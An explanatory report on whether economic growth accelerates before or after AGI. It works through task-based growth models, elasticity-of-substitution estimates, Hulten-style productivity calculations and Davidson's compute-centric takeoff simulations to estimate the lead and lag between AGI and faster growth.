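# Whether Economic Growth Accelerates Before or After AGI Arrives

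## The two dates and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive tasks that people do. Many forecasts of advanced AI predict when AGI will arrive. Others predict when economic growth will jump, because machines that do people's work could make output grow far faster than it does now. The two events may happen in different years, and it is not obvious which will come first.

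Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030, and a reader wants to know the first year in which the world economy will grow by more than 30 percent. That year would also be 2030 only if growth jumped as soon as AGI arrived. AI that can do most office work, but not all of it, might already push growth past 30 percent in 2029. Or growth might not pass 30 percent until 2035, or ever, because after AGI arrives firms could take years to change their routines and builders could take years to put up power stations. To convert the AGI forecast into a growth forecast, the reader has to define both events, then estimate which comes first and by how many years.

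### What AI has to be able to do

Growth economists use roughly the definition above. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, describes AGI as the ability to do every cognitive task at least as well as a skilled person. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might go from partly to fully capable, counts as cognitive any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. A plumber therefore does cognitive work when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do next, but not when handling the wrench.

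Some authors use a stricter threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) dates its transformation from the point when AI does every economically valuable task better than people, including physical tasks. That point should come later than cognitive AGI, unless robots catch up immediately, so the same acceleration in growth would follow it by less time or precede it by more.

Even with a fixed list of tasks, "AI can do it" can mean several things. A model may review commercial contracts well in a test where a researcher gives it clean documents. Davidson says AI can "readily" do a task only if adapting software and routines to the model would be profitable, and a firm that made this a priority could finish it within a year. He defines AGI as AI that can readily do practically all cognitive tasks. Even after AI meets that definition, a firm may need up to a year of work before AI reviews any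 of its contracts.

How much AI is actually used is another separate quantity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one input for the range of tasks AI affects and another for its spread across those tasks, so AI can review some contracts while lawyers still review the rest. In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), employers begin to replace workers only when the machine becomes cheap enough relative to the wage, and not always then. Chip supply also limits use, since a system that answers email perfectly can replace the world's correspondence clerks only if there are enough chips to run it at their combined volume.

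### What counts as an acceleration

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted output of the world economy. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when methods improve but not when firms simply buy more machines. AI can change some of these measures without changing others. A boom in data-centre construction raises GDP even if total factor productivity does not change. If people work shorter hours because AI does part of their job, labour productivity can rise while GDP stays flat.

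Economic growth is ordinarily slow and steady. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) estimates that output per person in the technologically leading countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, which also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up.

The growth threshold is the rate above that level at which growth counts as an acceleration, and where to set it is a matter of choice. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures how long world growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. Davidson regards growth of 5 percent, which the five-year average last exceeded in 1974, as a good sign that something very unusual is under way, provided it is not just recovery from a war or disaster. He expects people to struggle to keep up at 20 percent.

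Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that a 2022 forecasting tournament asked whether world output in any year would exceed its highest earlier level by more than 15 percent. The economist Ben Moll used the same threshold for a different quantity when he bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question closest to this report's subject is *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*. It asks how many years separate AGI from the first year in which world output is 25 percent above every earlier year. In the background text, the question's author, nostramus, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines "transformative AI" as software that would bring world growth to 20 to 30 percent a year, a tenfold acceleration comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

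"Explosive growth" usually means growth of at least 30 percent a year. Davidson (2021) and *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) both use this threshold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most careful definition, requiring world output to exceed 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from a collapse. If a catastrophe cut output from 100 to 75 and the next year restored it to 100, growth in the second year would be 33 percent, but the world would be no richer than before. The paper also specifies output as statistical agencies measure it, under conditions at least as good as today's.

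The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses doubling times instead of picking a growth rate. Under his definition, which Davidson discusses, the transition is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent.

People who predict "very fast growth" can mean very different things. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) list predictions of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic; 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner; and repeated doublings, which they read as 100 percent, from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates, since doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only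 4.7 percent a year.

| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (recent world rate) | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 percent | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| 15 percent | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 25 percent | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 13.8 |

### Lag minus lead

The conversion gap is the time from the arrival of AGI to the date when measured growth first passes the chosen threshold. It is negative if growth passes the threshold before AGI arrives. A reader who knows the gap can convert an AGI date into a growth date, or the reverse.

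Nobody can observe the gap yet, and guessing it directly mixes two quite different judgements. A third date pulls them apart: the date on which AI becomes capable enough that growth would pass the threshold if people used it wherever it paid. The lead is the number of years from that date to AGI. The lag is the number of years from that same date until the acceleration appears in measured output. Both start from the same point, so

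**gap = lag − lead.**

If AGI arrives in 2030 and the lead is two years, AI becomes capable enough to cause the acceleration in 2028. The gap then depends only on how long use and measurement take. If they take one year, growth passes the threshold in 2029, and the gap is 1 − 2 = −1 year. If they take five years, growth passes it in 2033, and the gap is 5 − 2 = +3 years.

The identity holds under any theory of growth, as long as growth eventually passes the threshold. The disagreement is over the sizes of the lead and the lag. On the lead, Korinek and colleagues have an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15 percent with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work, well short of AGI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues instead that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. Possible causes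 of the lag include slow retooling, regulation and gaps in the statistics.

Published forecasts differ in which of the three dates they refer to. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would produce 20 to 30 percent growth if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. A forecast of transformative AI in this sense gives the date when AI becomes capable enough, and a reader who wants the year in which the statistics show the jump must still add the lag. The survey that followed the 2022 tournament used the same term for measured world output above 115 percent of its earlier peak, which already includes the lag. Davidson warns that his GDP results leave out various possible delays, so they need a correction similar to the one for Cotra's definition.

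Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet they regard growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, the gap at a 30 percent threshold is at least a decade or so, and growth may never reach that level. Converting between the two dates at a high threshold therefore requires a probability that growth never reaches it, as well as a number of years.

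The gap also depends on the growth threshold, even within one economy and one course of events. AI needs to do less to lift growth to 5 percent than to 30 percent, so AI that can reach the lower threshold should arrive earlier, and growth's lead over AGI is longer. The lead shrinks as the threshold rises, and it turns negative if even AGI in full use could not deliver the required rate until the economy had been building chips, power plants and robots for some years.

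Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and the lag is two years at every growth threshold. At a threshold of 5 percent, the lead might be three years, which gives a gap of 2 − 3 = −1 and a growth date of 2029. At 30 percent, the economy might need two years of construction after AGI, a lead of −2, which gives a gap of 2 − (−2) = +4 and a growth date of 2034. Two people who disagree about whether growth comes before or after AGI could therefore both be describing this economy. To avoid counting the same years twice, construction time that even the most eager users could not skip belongs in the lead, and delay from hesitation, rules, reorganisation and record-keeping belongs in the lag.

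There is some reason to take a negative lead at 30 percent seriously. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that once machines can do all essential work, growth could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. The 30 percent threshold would then be at the top of the range even after full automation. Davidson's model also shows physical limits, since an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if machinery and technology are held fixed. That is still enough for a little over five years of growth at 30 percent, so scarce machinery does not by itself rule out an early jump, but it makes the speed of construction more important at higher thresholds.

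### Why partial automation helps less than it seems to

The length of the lead depends on what an economy gains when machines take over some work and people keep the rest. Economists study this with task-based models, in which production requires many tasks and each is done by labour or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from labour to machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026) write in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the main benefit comes from rapidly improving machines replacing slowly improving people on more and more of the work.

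A hairdresser working alone might spend 30 minutes cutting each customer's hair and 10 minutes on bookings, accounts and orders. If software takes over the office work at almost no cost, the hairdresser can serve a third more people in a day. But this gain comes only once. Even software a thousand times better would add nothing further, because cutting, now the bottleneck task, still takes 30 minutes per customer.

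The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the shop it is close to zero, since no amount of bookkeeping replaces a haircut. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and output cannot grow far ahead of the slowest task. When it is above one, an abundance of one task can largely make up for a shortage of another. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity across tasks at 0.5. At that value, if the price of an automated task halves relative to other tasks, its use relative to them rises by only about 40 percent, and its share of spending falls. They note that estimates range from below one to above one, so 0.5 is more a reasonable choice than a settled fact.

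Meanwhile, spending shifts towards work that machines have not improved. As the rest of the economy grows richer, a hair salon has to pay its hairdressers more to keep them from leaving for other jobs, although they cut no faster than before. Haircuts become more expensive compared with machine-made goods, and people keep buying them. Through this process, known as the Baumol effect, activities with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending and increasingly slow the growth of the whole economy. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

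A bottleneck can ease before machines can do the work, though, if displaced workers move into it. If the shop had employed a receptionist, software that took over the job would free that person to learn to cut hair. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth from the research group Epoch AI, simulates two extremes, one where displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining tasks and one where they leave the labour force permanently.

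A one-off gain can also be fast. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that arguments from the Baumol effect are usually compatible with a large rise in the level of output, and that such a rise means fast growth if it happens in a short time. The hairdresser's extra third comes to about 3 percent a year if spread over ten years, but in a single year it would exceed even the 30 percent threshold.

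## Working out how much growth partial automation can give

The hairdresser's gain depended on how much of the work the software took over, how much cheaper that work became, and how many years the change took. The same three numbers give a rough estimate of the gain for a whole economy. Working through the calculation by hand is useful because published forecasts differ so widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent.

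### The cost-saving rule

Suppose bookkeeping takes 2 of every 100 dollars that an economy spends on production, and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper. The economy can now make everything it made before for 99.40 dollars. It can use the freed workers and machines to make about 0.6 percent more. Economists call this Hulten's theorem:

**productivity gain ≈ share of total cost affected × cost saving on that share.**

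If AI lowers the cost of several tasks, the total gain is the sum of the gains from each. The rule needs no estimate of the elasticity of substitution, because when a saving is small, how firms rearrange their spending hardly affects the result. Korinek and colleagues point out that the rule holds approximately in any efficient economy where doubling all inputs doubles output.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the rule to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made the same calculation with their own inputs. Both forecasts multiply four numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI can affect, the portion of that work where using AI is cost-effective, the saving in labour costs there, and labour's share of the cost. Labour's share is included because the saving applies to wages, not to the cost of buildings and machines.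 The table compares these inputs with those Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030. All of them come from the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Portion where firms use AI | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
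| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total gain (percent) | 0.66 | 6.8 | 0.72 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| Years | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.25 |

Korinek and colleagues express the cost saving as a logarithm, so their 0.30 means that costs fall by 26 percent and their 0.80 means that they fall by 55 percent. The two 2024 forecasts differ tenfold because Aghion and Bunel assume three times as much affected work, about twice as much use and one and a half times the saving, and these differences multiply.

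Some of these inputs are now out of date. Acemoglu's 20 percent for affected work was meant to cover a decade, but Korinek and colleagues estimate that by late 2025 people were already making significant use of AI on 14 percent of the economy's work. That estimate is conservative because it draws only on use of Anthropic's Claude and gives half weight to cases where Claude merely helps. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving is also now at the low end, since field trials and leading firms suggest 26 to 36 percent, and one estimate from conversations with Claude implies about 80 percent. His figure for use is less dated. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of the affected work at only about 10 percent in mid-2026, far below Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent.

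Multiplying the mid-2026 readings gives 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025, or 0.0038 with the higher saving of 0.45. By this estimate, AI has already raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.38 percent since 2024, compared with the 0.66 percent Acemoglu expected over ten years, though the definitions differ a little from his.

The rule becomes unreliable when savings are large, because a task's share of spending changes as the task gets cheaper. With an elasticity below one, the share shrinks, so each further saving adds less. The error is still modest in the extreme scenario, where the rule gives a gain of 14.4 percent and the full model gives 13.4. But if a task became free, a saving of 100 percent, the rule would give a gain equal to the task's share of cost whatever the elasticity, while the true gain could be much smaller or many times larger.

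### When part of the work becomes free

Jones and Tonetti calculate the true gain for the extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else in the economy changes. The result is an upper limit on the gain, because real AI needs chips and electricity.

Their starting point is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

**Y = ( Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))**

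Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is that task's importance and σ is the elasticity. Raising both sides to the power (σ−1)/σ removes the outer exponent and leaves a sum with two parts, one for the tasks that AI takes over and one for the tasks that stay as they were. In a competitive market, each part's share of the sum equals its share of spending. So if the automated tasks begin with a share s of spending, they make up s of the sum and the remaining tasks make up 1 − s.

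When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The automated part therefore drops out, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Because the exponent is negative, a smaller sum means a larger output:

**new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).**

At σ = 0.5 the exponent on the right is 1, so if a third of production becomes free, output rises to 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 times its old level.

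Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti treat half of that share, or a third of GDP, as pay for cognitive work. The table adds a row for automating half of cognitive work and another for automating 95 percent of all work, including physical work.

| Work that becomes free | Cost share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
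| Software | 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of cognitive work | one sixth | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.73 |
| All cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 95 percent of all work | 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti report 1.18 for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 1.19. Cognitive work's cost share is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues classify 62 percent of workers as cognitive and put labour's share of income at 60 percent, which makes cognitive work 37 percent of output and raises the middle figure from 1.50 to 1.60.

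If all cognitive work is free, the economy has AGI and more chips than it needs. The row for all cognitive work therefore shows how much AGI alone could raise output before anyone builds more robots or factories, and the rows above it cover anything short of AGI. At σ = 0.5, freeing the first half of cognitive work raises output by 20 percent, and freeing the second half raises it by another 25 percent. At σ = 0.75, the increases are 73 and 95 percent. The larger gains come from the second half, which shortens the time by which faster growth precedes AGI.

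### How easily tasks replace one another

The gain from free cognitive work rises from 19 percent at σ = 0.3 to 238 percent at σ = 0.75, so the estimate depends heavily on which value of σ is right.

Most of the evidence concerns a related quantity, how easily firms replace labour in general with capital in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues of many studies, which arrives at an average of 0.3, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young. They treat all of these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because when wages rise, firms both shift spending between tasks and automate some tasks, and the estimates include both responses. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3.

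They find further support in the share of US business income that goes to information technology. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing became far cheaper throughout, and a share that falls along with the price suggests an elasticity below one. The exact elasticity can't be worked out from the share, because firms also moved new tasks onto computers over the same years, which pushed the share up and probably explains part of the rise in the 1990s.

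The 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use comes from Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Burstein, Morales and Vogel also compared occupations but obtained values above one, so this method does not establish the value.

All of these estimates describe machines that could do only some of people's work. Trammell and Korinek accept that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most one today, and see the central question as whether AI will make capital a much closer substitute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly criticises Jones and Tonetti for fitting their model to more than 40 years of data when AI may be changing the quantities they treat as fixed.

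For AI that still leaves many tasks to people, 0.3 to 0.7 is a reasonable but wide range for the elasticity of substitution. Free cognitive work multiplies output by 1.19 at 0.3 and by 2.6 at 0.7. The gains rise steeply above that range, and the same formula multiplies output by 38 at 0.9.

### Turning a level into a growth rate

As with the hairdresser's extra third, the growth rate that a ceiling implies depends on how many years the gain takes:

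**added annual growth = (total gain)^(1/years) − 1.**

For free cognitive work, the three ceilings become:

| Elasticity | Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 3 years | In 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.8 percent a year | 6.0 percent a year | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.50 times | 4.1 percent a year | 14.5 percent a year | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 3.38 times | 12.9 percent a year | 50 percent a year | 238 percent |

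An economy with an elasticity of 0.5 that automates in three years gains 14.5 percent a year, while one with an elasticity of 0.75, and so weaker bottlenecks, gains 12.9 percent a year if it takes ten years to automate. The pace of automation therefore matters about as much as the bottlenecks, and people who agree about the bottlenecks can still expect very different growth.

In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay reports a 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive labour. He thinks changes of that size will take a few decades. Over 20 years, a 19 percent gain adds less than 1 percent a year. The low forecast therefore depends on two separate assumptions, strong bottlenecks and slow automation, and the evidence for an elasticity of 0.3 supports only the first.

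The same calculation can show how quickly the gain from automation must arrive to reach a given growth rate. To raise world growth from its usual 3 percent to 30 percent, AI must multiply output by an extra 1.30 ÷ 1.03 = 1.262 each year. Dividing the logarithm of the total gain by the logarithm of 1.262 gives the maximum number of years over which the gain can be spread while keeping growth at 30 percent.

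| Elasticity | Growth of 5 percent | Growth of 15 percent | Growth of 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 years | 1.6 years | out of reach |
| 0.5 | 21 years | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.75 | 63 years | 11 years | 5.2 years |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the economy would grow only about 23 percent in the following year even if all cognitive work became free overnight. At 0.5, growth could reach 30 percent if the economy absorbed the whole change in under two years. If only half of cognitive work became free, an elasticity of 0.5 would still allow growth of 15 percent, as long as the change took no more than about 20 months. Growth of 5 percent requires much less, and AI could produce it well before AGI.

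These figures assume that the gain arrives evenly, but it probably would not. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by 32 percent over six years, an average of 4.8 percent a year, but most of the gain comes at the end, and growth in the final year exceeds 15 percent. A growth date depends on the first year above the threshold, so the fastest year matters more than the average. Growth must fall back once a one-off gain is complete, but that does not change the date.

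### What changes when inputs can grow

The ceiling formula holds fixed everything outside the automated tasks, but in a real economy firms would invest, workers would change jobs and researchers would use AI.

AI also raises growth by making machines more profitable, which leads firms to buy more of them. In the extreme scenario, a productivity gain of 13.4 percent comes with a GDP gain of 32.4 percent because the economy has 56 percent more capital than it would have had without AI. The GDP gain is 21 percent if investors respond weakly to higher returns, and 43 percent if they supply as much capital as firms want at the old rate of return.

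Investment also adds more to growth as machines do more of the work. In a standard growth model, 1 percent of productivity growth eventually produces 1/(1 − k) percent of output growth, where k is the share of income that goes to capital. The multiplier arises because extra output pays for extra machines, which produce still more output. If k is 33 percent, the multiplier is 1.5. Trammell and Korinek consider full automation in which land, which receives 5 percent of income, is the only input that cannot grow, and the multiplier is then 20. In the extreme scenario, capital receives 55 percent of income and the multiplier would be about 2.2, so most of this effect arrives only when little human work remains.

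A growing stock of AI labour also raises growth. Coey proposes adding "digital workers" to the production function as a separate input that firms can build up through investment, unlike the human workforce, which grows slowly. *GATE* similarly separates the range of tasks that AI can do from the number of AI workers available for each. The ceiling already allows for unlimited AI labour in the automated tasks, so a shortage of chips keeps output below it at first, and adding AI workers closes the gap over time. More AI workers can lift output above the ceiling only by taking on tasks outside the automated share.

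Workers who move into the remaining tasks raise the ceiling, and the formula leaves this out. In the hairdresser example, with an elasticity close to zero, the formula gives almost no gain from free bookkeeping because it treats the ten saved minutes as idle. The extra third came entirely from spending those minutes on haircuts.

Across the whole economy, if all displaced cognitive workers took up physical work and did it as well as the people already there, physical labour would double. At σ = 0.5, the old calculation was 1 ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1.5, with one third for physical work and one third for capital. Doubling physical labour halves the first third, which raises the ceiling to 1 ÷ (1/6 + 1/3) = 2. At σ = 0.3 the ceiling rises from 1.19 to 1.48, and at σ = 0.75 from 3.38 to 4.7. Retraining on that scale would take years, and some people would never make the change, so the true figure should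 lie between the old and new ceilings. Korinek and colleagues find a smaller but still noticeable effect by 2030. In their extreme scenario, GDP rises by 37 percent if cognitive workers' wages adjust at once, and by 29 percent if they adjust very slowly and more of those workers are unemployed.

Faster research also raises growth, though perhaps not soon. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending rises in line with GDP. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Keeping research at that higher level would eventually make the stock about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades. They say their estimate is probably too low because new ideas in their model do not help automate further tasks.

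Coey expects a larger effect. Inventions would earn the most on the tasks that hold output back, so researchers have a strong reason to concentrate on them. AI may also make people better at the remaining tasks by working with them rather than replacing them. Both would weaken the bottlenecks, which the ceiling calculation holds fixed. But in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly even though new ideas speed up automation. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automated research would speed up a transformation driven by automated production, but might not start one by itself.

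## Models in which growth accelerates before full automation

How much growth partial automation produces depends on how quickly it happens, which the ceiling calculation does not estimate. Several other models are designed to estimate this pace. In the most ambitious of them, the economy produces AI from chips, research and money, so better AI raises output and higher output funds better AI. Growth in these models usually accelerates years before AI can do every task.

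### How computing power and output feed each other

The loop has five steps:

1. A developer trains an AI system with more computing power than the last one.
2. The new system can do some tasks that earlier systems could not.
3. Firms give those tasks to AI, the people who used to do them take on other work, and the economy produces more.
4. The larger economy spends more on chips, data centres and AI research.
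5. The extra spending pays for a larger training run, and the loop begins again.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, add two shorter feedback loops that can operate before the whole economy grows. AI that helps engineers design chips makes computing cheaper, and AI that helps researchers improve training methods gets more out of each chip. Both lead to better AI, which helps more with the next round of research.

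Modellers combine these influences into one quantity, effective compute:

**effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent.**

The largest training run has 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 times as much effective compute if algorithms become twice as efficient, a dollar buys 50 percent more computation, and the budget doubles. An assumption of these models is that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks.

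Growth can accelerate before the loop finishes because growth depends on how many tasks AI takes over each year and how much each is worth. An economy can therefore grow very fast while people still do half the work. But the loop also brings AGI closer, so a stronger loop does not necessarily lengthen the time between the acceleration and AGI.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulates all three loops in his Full Takeoff Model. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations and training AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, would take 10³². Going from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it would therefore take 10,000 times more effective compute.

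Davidson assumes that once AI can automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending on chip research grows by about 17 percent a year instead of 4 percent. He also assumes that the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a limit. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research makes computation about 32 times cheaper.

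With human investment alone, AI would take about 12 years to cross the gap in his best-guess case. When AI also does some of the research and raises GDP, crossing it takes about five years.

Davidson estimates the effect on output with a task-based model that has an elasticity of substitution of about two thirds, near the top of the reasonable range. In a simplified version without machinery, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, because people can concentrate on the other half. With unlimited AI labour, output could rise eightfold. The full model reserves some tasks for machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace, so a shortage of machines limits the gain.

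Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs and recorded how quickly gross world product was doubling at various times before AI could do all cognitive tasks. A doubling time of T years corresponds to an annual growth rate of 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median GWP doubling time in years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.3 percent |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.6 percent |
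| 2 | 2.4 | 33 percent |
| 1 | 0.7 | 170 percent |

If growth rises smoothly between these points, it passes 5 percent about 8 years before AGI, 15 percent about 3.7 years before and 30 percent about 2.2 years before. Firms in the model use AI as soon as it is ready, so these figures are leads rather than conversion gaps. Unlike AGI, the end point also requires enough chips to replace every worker, but Davidson finds that a shortage of chips for running AI rarely holds automation back.

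The median time for AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them is 2.9 years. Growth therefore typically reaches 5 percent before AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and 30 percent soon after AI passes that point. The comparison is rough because Davidson calculates each median separately, so a single simulation need not follow the path in the table.

The leads are also too long to fit with AGI arriving soon. With AGI in 2030 and an 8-year lead for 5 percent growth, the AI of 2022 could already have raised world growth to 5 percent if firms had used it fully. Yet Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

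His results suggest a shorter lead if AGI is easier to build. When he reran the simulations with a median training requirement 100,000 times lower, the median date for full cognitive automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the time from 20 percent to 100 percent automation fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. If the leads shrink in the same proportion, growth would pass 5 percent four to five years before AGI and 30 percent a little over one year before.

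The size of the difficulty gap is the weakest part of the evidence. Davidson estimates it partly from how intelligence varies with brain size and partly from the improvement between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, the second of which used about 300 times as much training computation. An outside reviewer objects in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that progress within one field is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. AI mastered the board game Go long before it could do many ordinary jobs. The reviewer also argues that averaging Davidson's estimates makes the gap too small, because several of them are minimum values. A wider gap would lengthen the lead.

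But the same reviewer thinks that a new training or prompting method could bring full automation within a few years, which would shorten the lead. The reviewer compares the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, and suggests starting the model in 2012 to see whether it predicts the following decade. The estimated leads depend on guesses that have not been tested in this way.

After allowing for sudden jumps in capability and for practical delays, Davidson gives a median of 3 years for the move from 20 percent to 100 percent, with a 10 percent chance that it takes less than 0.3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 20 years.

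### When some tasks are very hard or never automated

Davidson's model assumes that a large enough training run guarantees full automation. The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* drops that assumption, because laws may reserve some jobs for people and customers may prefer a human. For example, when the start-up DoNotPay planned to have GPT-4 advise a lawyer during a court case, several state bar associations threatened the company with criminal charges.

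The writer ran the model with automation stopping permanently at various shares of tasks:

| Share of tasks where automation stops | Peak annual growth of GWP | Period of growth above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 85 percent | from 2037 onwards |
| 99 percent | 81 percent | 2037 to 2100 |
| 95 percent | 71 percent | 2037 to 2084 |
| 90 percent | 60 percent | 2038 to 2072 |
| 80 percent | 44 percent | 2038 to 2052 |
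| 60 percent | 23 percent | 2038 to 2048 |
| 40 percent | 12 percent | 2044 to 2049 |
| 20 percent | 6 percent | none |

Bottlenecks eventually bring growth back down in every row except the top one, but too late to affect when it first passes 10 percent. That happens in 2037 or 2038 whether automation stops at 60 percent of tasks or never stops. Automating the last 40 percent of tasks therefore barely changes that date, but it has a large effect on how high growth goes.

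For growth to reach 30 percent, AI must automate somewhere between 60 and 80 percent of tasks. If AI cannot automate more than 60 percent, neither AGI nor 30 percent growth ever arrives. If the law sets the 60 percent limit, AGI can still arrive because AI can do the forbidden tasks, but growth peaks at 23 percent. A forecaster who expects strict and lasting rules should therefore assign some probability to AGI without 30 percent growth.

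The writer also tested the model with a long tail of hard tasks, which AI can eventually do but only with far more computing power. Without the tail, full automation comes 5 years after growth first reaches double digits, close to the 4.7 years that Davidson's medians imply for a threshold of 10 percent. The next table shows this gap in years when there is a tail.

| Share of tasks in the tail | 1,000 times more compute | 1 million times more | 1 billion times more |
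|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 30 percent | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 50 percent | 9 | 16 | 41 |

The tail delays double-digit growth by only two or three years, from 2035 to 2037 or 2038. In the most extreme case, it delays full automation from about 2040 to about 2079, so the gap between the two widens almost entirely because full automation comes later. Peak growth falls from 109 percent to between 35 and 75 percent, which is still above every threshold used here.

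The expected date of faster growth therefore depends on why AGI is expected late. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 because a few tasks are exceptionally hard should expect growth to rise decades earlier, but not someone who expects slow AI progress on every task. The date also depends on which tasks are hard. The writer gives robotics as an example, but difficult physical work would delay full automation without delaying AGI, which requires only cognitive tasks. Growth would then rise nearer to five years before AGI.

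### GATE

Davidson assumes how much people will invest, whereas in *GATE* an imaginary planner chooses investment each year to maximise the value of everything people consume, now and in future. The planner can buy chips and factories, pay for research into better hardware or software, and divide computing power between training new AI, which can do more kinds of task, and running more copies of existing AI. Building equipment quickly costs more than building it slowly, so the planner cannot expand everything at once.

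Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praises it for separating hardware from software. A better chip design improves only chips made afterwards, whereas a better algorithm can get more out of every chip already installed. Software progress can therefore raise AI's output faster than replacing old chips could.

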